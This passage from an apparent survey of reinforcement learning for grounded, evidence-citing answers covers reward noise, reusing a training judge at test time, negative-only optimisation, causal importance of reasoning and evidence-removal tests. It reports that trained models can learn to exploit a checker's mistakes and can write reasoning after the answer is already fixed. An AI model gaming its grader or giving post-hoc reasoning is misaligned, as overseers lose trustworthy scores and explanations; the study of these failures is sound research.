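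Two papers appear to disagree about how much reward errors matter, but Gupta and Joshi point out that they tested different kinds of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reversed the rewards for up to 15% of groups, chosen at random, in a coding task, and the best result stayed within two points of training with correct rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so it rewarded mistakes that the model was already inclined to make. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

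Wrong acceptances also seem worse than wrong rejections. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to program. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

Nearly all of this research concerns mathematics or code, and 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. An entailment checker's errors are probably more predictable than random flips, because they depend on how a sentence is worded. Chen and colleagues used 200 labelled examples to set MedAgent-R1's threshold at 0.7, where the checker caught 84% of the unsupported claims. If its misses were independent, a response with one unsupported claim would pass the gate about 16% of the time, and a response with three would pass only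 0.4% of the time. But if the three claims shared a style that the checker tends to accept, they could all pass.

### Which studies test with the checker they trained with?

Testing a model with the checker used in training can hide these errors, because a model that has learned to exploit the checker's mistakes will also score well on the test. VERITAS has this weakness, since the same distilled judge supplied both its training reward and its test scores for using passages. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.819, which corrects for chance agreement). With so few examples, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had supplied the judge's training labels, agreed with the researcher on 85.

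Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate judge, but only for existing agents. On Natural Questions, Claude and the smaller judge agreed on 88% of the thoughts of the ordinary Search-R1, but only 73% of those of the version with the format reward. For that version, the smaller judge approved 34% of the thoughts and Claude approved 24%. The smaller judge was trained on Search-R1's trajectories, so it may be less reliable for a model that behaves differently. Since training is meant to change a model's behaviour, a judge that is accurate at the start may become less accurate as training continues.

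Other studies of grounding vary in how far they separate the two roles:

| Study | Checker in training | Checker in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Its own 14-billion-parameter judge | The same judge |
| *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* | A language-model judge | The same judge |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | A language-model judge with rubrics | The same judge |
| FaithRL, for reasoning steps | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model |
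| EvidenceRL | An entailment checker | The same checker and a second one |
| CANOE, for long answers | Whether the model can recover the short answer | MiniCheck |
| Faithful GRPO, for visual claims | A judge model | GPT-5.4 |
| MedAgent-R1 | An entailment checker | GPT-5.5 and physicians |

EvidenceRL's gains shrank considerably with the second checker, but MedAgent-R1's improvement held up better. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims, half from the model trained only for correct answers and half from the gated model. They judged 29.9% of the first model's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated model's. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these figures don't estimate the overall rates, but they confirm that the gap between the models is large. The physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of the claims.

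Adding more language-model judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The survey cites a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Having people check a small sample probably helps more than adding a third or fourth judge.

### Learning only from failures

If a checker's rejections are more reliable than its approvals, a training method can ignore the approvals. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of code. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still fail on untested inputs. Across three sets of coding problems, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

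Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and does not reinforce accepted ones directly. For each rejected answer, it reduces

L = (2/β) log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)

where π_θ/π_ref is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. In this formula β controls how quickly the pressure fades once the answer has become rarer than it was in the reference model. The program also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the checker accepted. A group in which every answer fails therefore has no effect, because nothing in it indicates what the model should do instead.

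In the museum example with four accepted answers out of eight, NOPO would push down the four rejected answers at half strength and would not directly reinforce the accepted ones, including the two that were unsupported. Those two could still become more common, because the probability taken from the rejected answers moves to other possible answers.

Xu and colleagues measured the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five tests. For Qwen3-4B, it was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. The tests covered code, logic and mathematics, so whether NOPO would improve grounding is unknown. Success within 16 attempts is also weak evidence that the single answer a user would see is correct.

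The method would suit grounding failures that a program can detect with certainty, such as a citation to a document that nobody supplied. It would be riskier for judging whether a source supports a claim, because good judges reject some valid claims. The physicians who checked MedAgent-R1 accepted 82% of the medical claims that required a small inference from their source, while GPT-5.5 accepted only 68%.

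### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Even a perfect checker of support wouldn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the reasoning short. They stop it after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its eventual answer. With T tokens of reasoning in total, the score is

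CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the model's probability of answering 1987 was 0.9 before it began reasoning and stayed there throughout, its CIR would be 0. If the probability was 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the CIR would be about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

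They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason. The researchers also deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, to see if the reasoning pointed clearly to one conclusion. This second measure fell on 17 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning had probably contributed nothing.

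A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before the reinforcement learning worked as a remedy. So did adding the two measures to the reward, which improved them without reducing accuracy. These results suggest that low causal faithfulness results from what the reward leaves out, and that developers can correct it.

However, the puzzles came without documents, and a low CIR doesn't mean that a model ignored its evidence. A model could read the museum's history, settle on 1987 immediately and write its reasoning afterwards. The reasoning would then have no effect on the answer, even though the answer depended entirely on the history. Researchers have to change the evidence to test whether a model relies on it.

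### Altering or removing the decisive passage

The simplest such test changes one fact. *RAG-Stress* (2026) asks a model each question without documents, then with a passage that supports the correct answer, and then with the same passage edited only in the statement that contains the answer, so that it supports a different one. If a model answers correctly from memory but switches when that statement changes, the passage must have caused the switch. CANOE has produced evidence of this kind. After training, its models gave more of the false answers in altered passages, and those answers are unlikely to have come from memory.

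Chen and colleagues instead replaced everything that MedAgent-R1 retrieved with results for unrelated questions, or with a note that the search had found nothing. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Normal evidence | Unrelated evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.64 | 61.25 | 57.88 |
| The same, then GRPO for correct answers only | 74.56 | 69.38 | 67.75 |
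| The same, then GRPO with the gate | 75.12 | 58.50 | 54.63 |

The two GRPO models were about equally accurate with normal evidence. With unrelated evidence, accuracy fell by 5.18 points for the model trained only for correct answers and by 16.62 points for the model trained with the gated reward. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding grounding can make a model's answers depend more on what it retrieves.

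The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The paper describes the test as covering 800 questions, but the figures for normal evidence are identical to the averages over the full benchmarks, which contain thousands. The first column therefore seems to come from different questions than the other two. Those two columns don't have this problem, and the GRPO models differ by 11 and 13 points in them.

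A larger loss is partly a drawback, because when the search fails, the gated model gives more wrong answers to questions that the other model can answer from memory. Some of those losses could be cases where it declined to choose, which would be the right behaviour for a grounded model but counts as an error in a multiple-choice test. The test shows that evidence affects answers on average, but not that the claims the model cites decided a particular answer. Chen and colleagues state that their method enforces grounding and not causal faithfulness.

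Deleting only the passage that settles the question is a better test for a model that may refuse to answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) did this with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and repeatedly searched for and removed other passages that gave the answer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 47% of these questions before training and between 3% and 14% after training with Search-R1's method.

But the untrained model's refusals weren't a good sign of grounding either. The models the researchers tested refused only 5 to 10 points less often when they left the passage in place than when they removed it. A refusal rate on unanswerable questions therefore means little without the rate for the same questions when the evidence is included.

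The EchoSpec training method gives a correct answer the full reward only if the agent has retrieved the decisive passage, and a quarter of the reward if it hasn't. The trained Qwen model refused 37.6% of questions when the passage was missing and 27.8% when it was present, a gap of 9.8 points, which is barely better than usual. A Llama model did much better, with refusal rates of 52.5% and 25.0%, a gap of 27.5 points.

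The researchers' other test left the true passage in place and added eight paraphrases of a false claim. This made Search-R1 abandon 69% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 29% for the EchoSpec model. Removing the condition on the reward made no clear difference, so the condition doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the benefit came from supervised fine-tuning on searches that continued past the false claims, followed by reinforcement learning. An agent can meet a condition of this kind by finding a passage, even if it doesn't use it.

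### Rewarding the effect of the evidence

A few groups have turned such tests into rewards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure how much the latest search results affect the agent's next thought and query:

s = (1/m) [log π(next step | results visible) − log π(next step | results hidden)]

Here m is the number of tokens in the next step. The program hides the results by preventing the model from attending to them while it scores those tokens, and changes nothing else. Suppose a search reveals that Anna Holm founded the museum. The thought "I need Anna Holm's date of birth" would be very unlikely without that result, so it would score highly. "I need to search again" would be about as likely either way, so it would score close to 0. This reward should therefore discourage the empty thoughts that Search-R1 wrote under the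 format reward.

Rewarding an agent when a search result affects its next step would not discourage it from following a false passage, because a misleading result can affect that step as much as a true one. The method relies on a separate reward for the final answer to correct this. Guo and colleagues report that agents trained with both rewards less often searched merely to confirm conclusions they had already reached.

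The choice of comparison also matters. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search according to how much more its results help than other text in the same place. Using random documents as the other text gave an average exact match of 0.430 on seven question sets. Using the search engine's lowest-ranked results gave 0.414, because these were often on the same topic and so made the useful results look less valuable. Removing the documents gave 0.403, which the paper attributes to the shorter input changing the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Tests of trained models could be distorted in the same way, so replacing the museum's history with another document of similar length should be more informative than deleting it.
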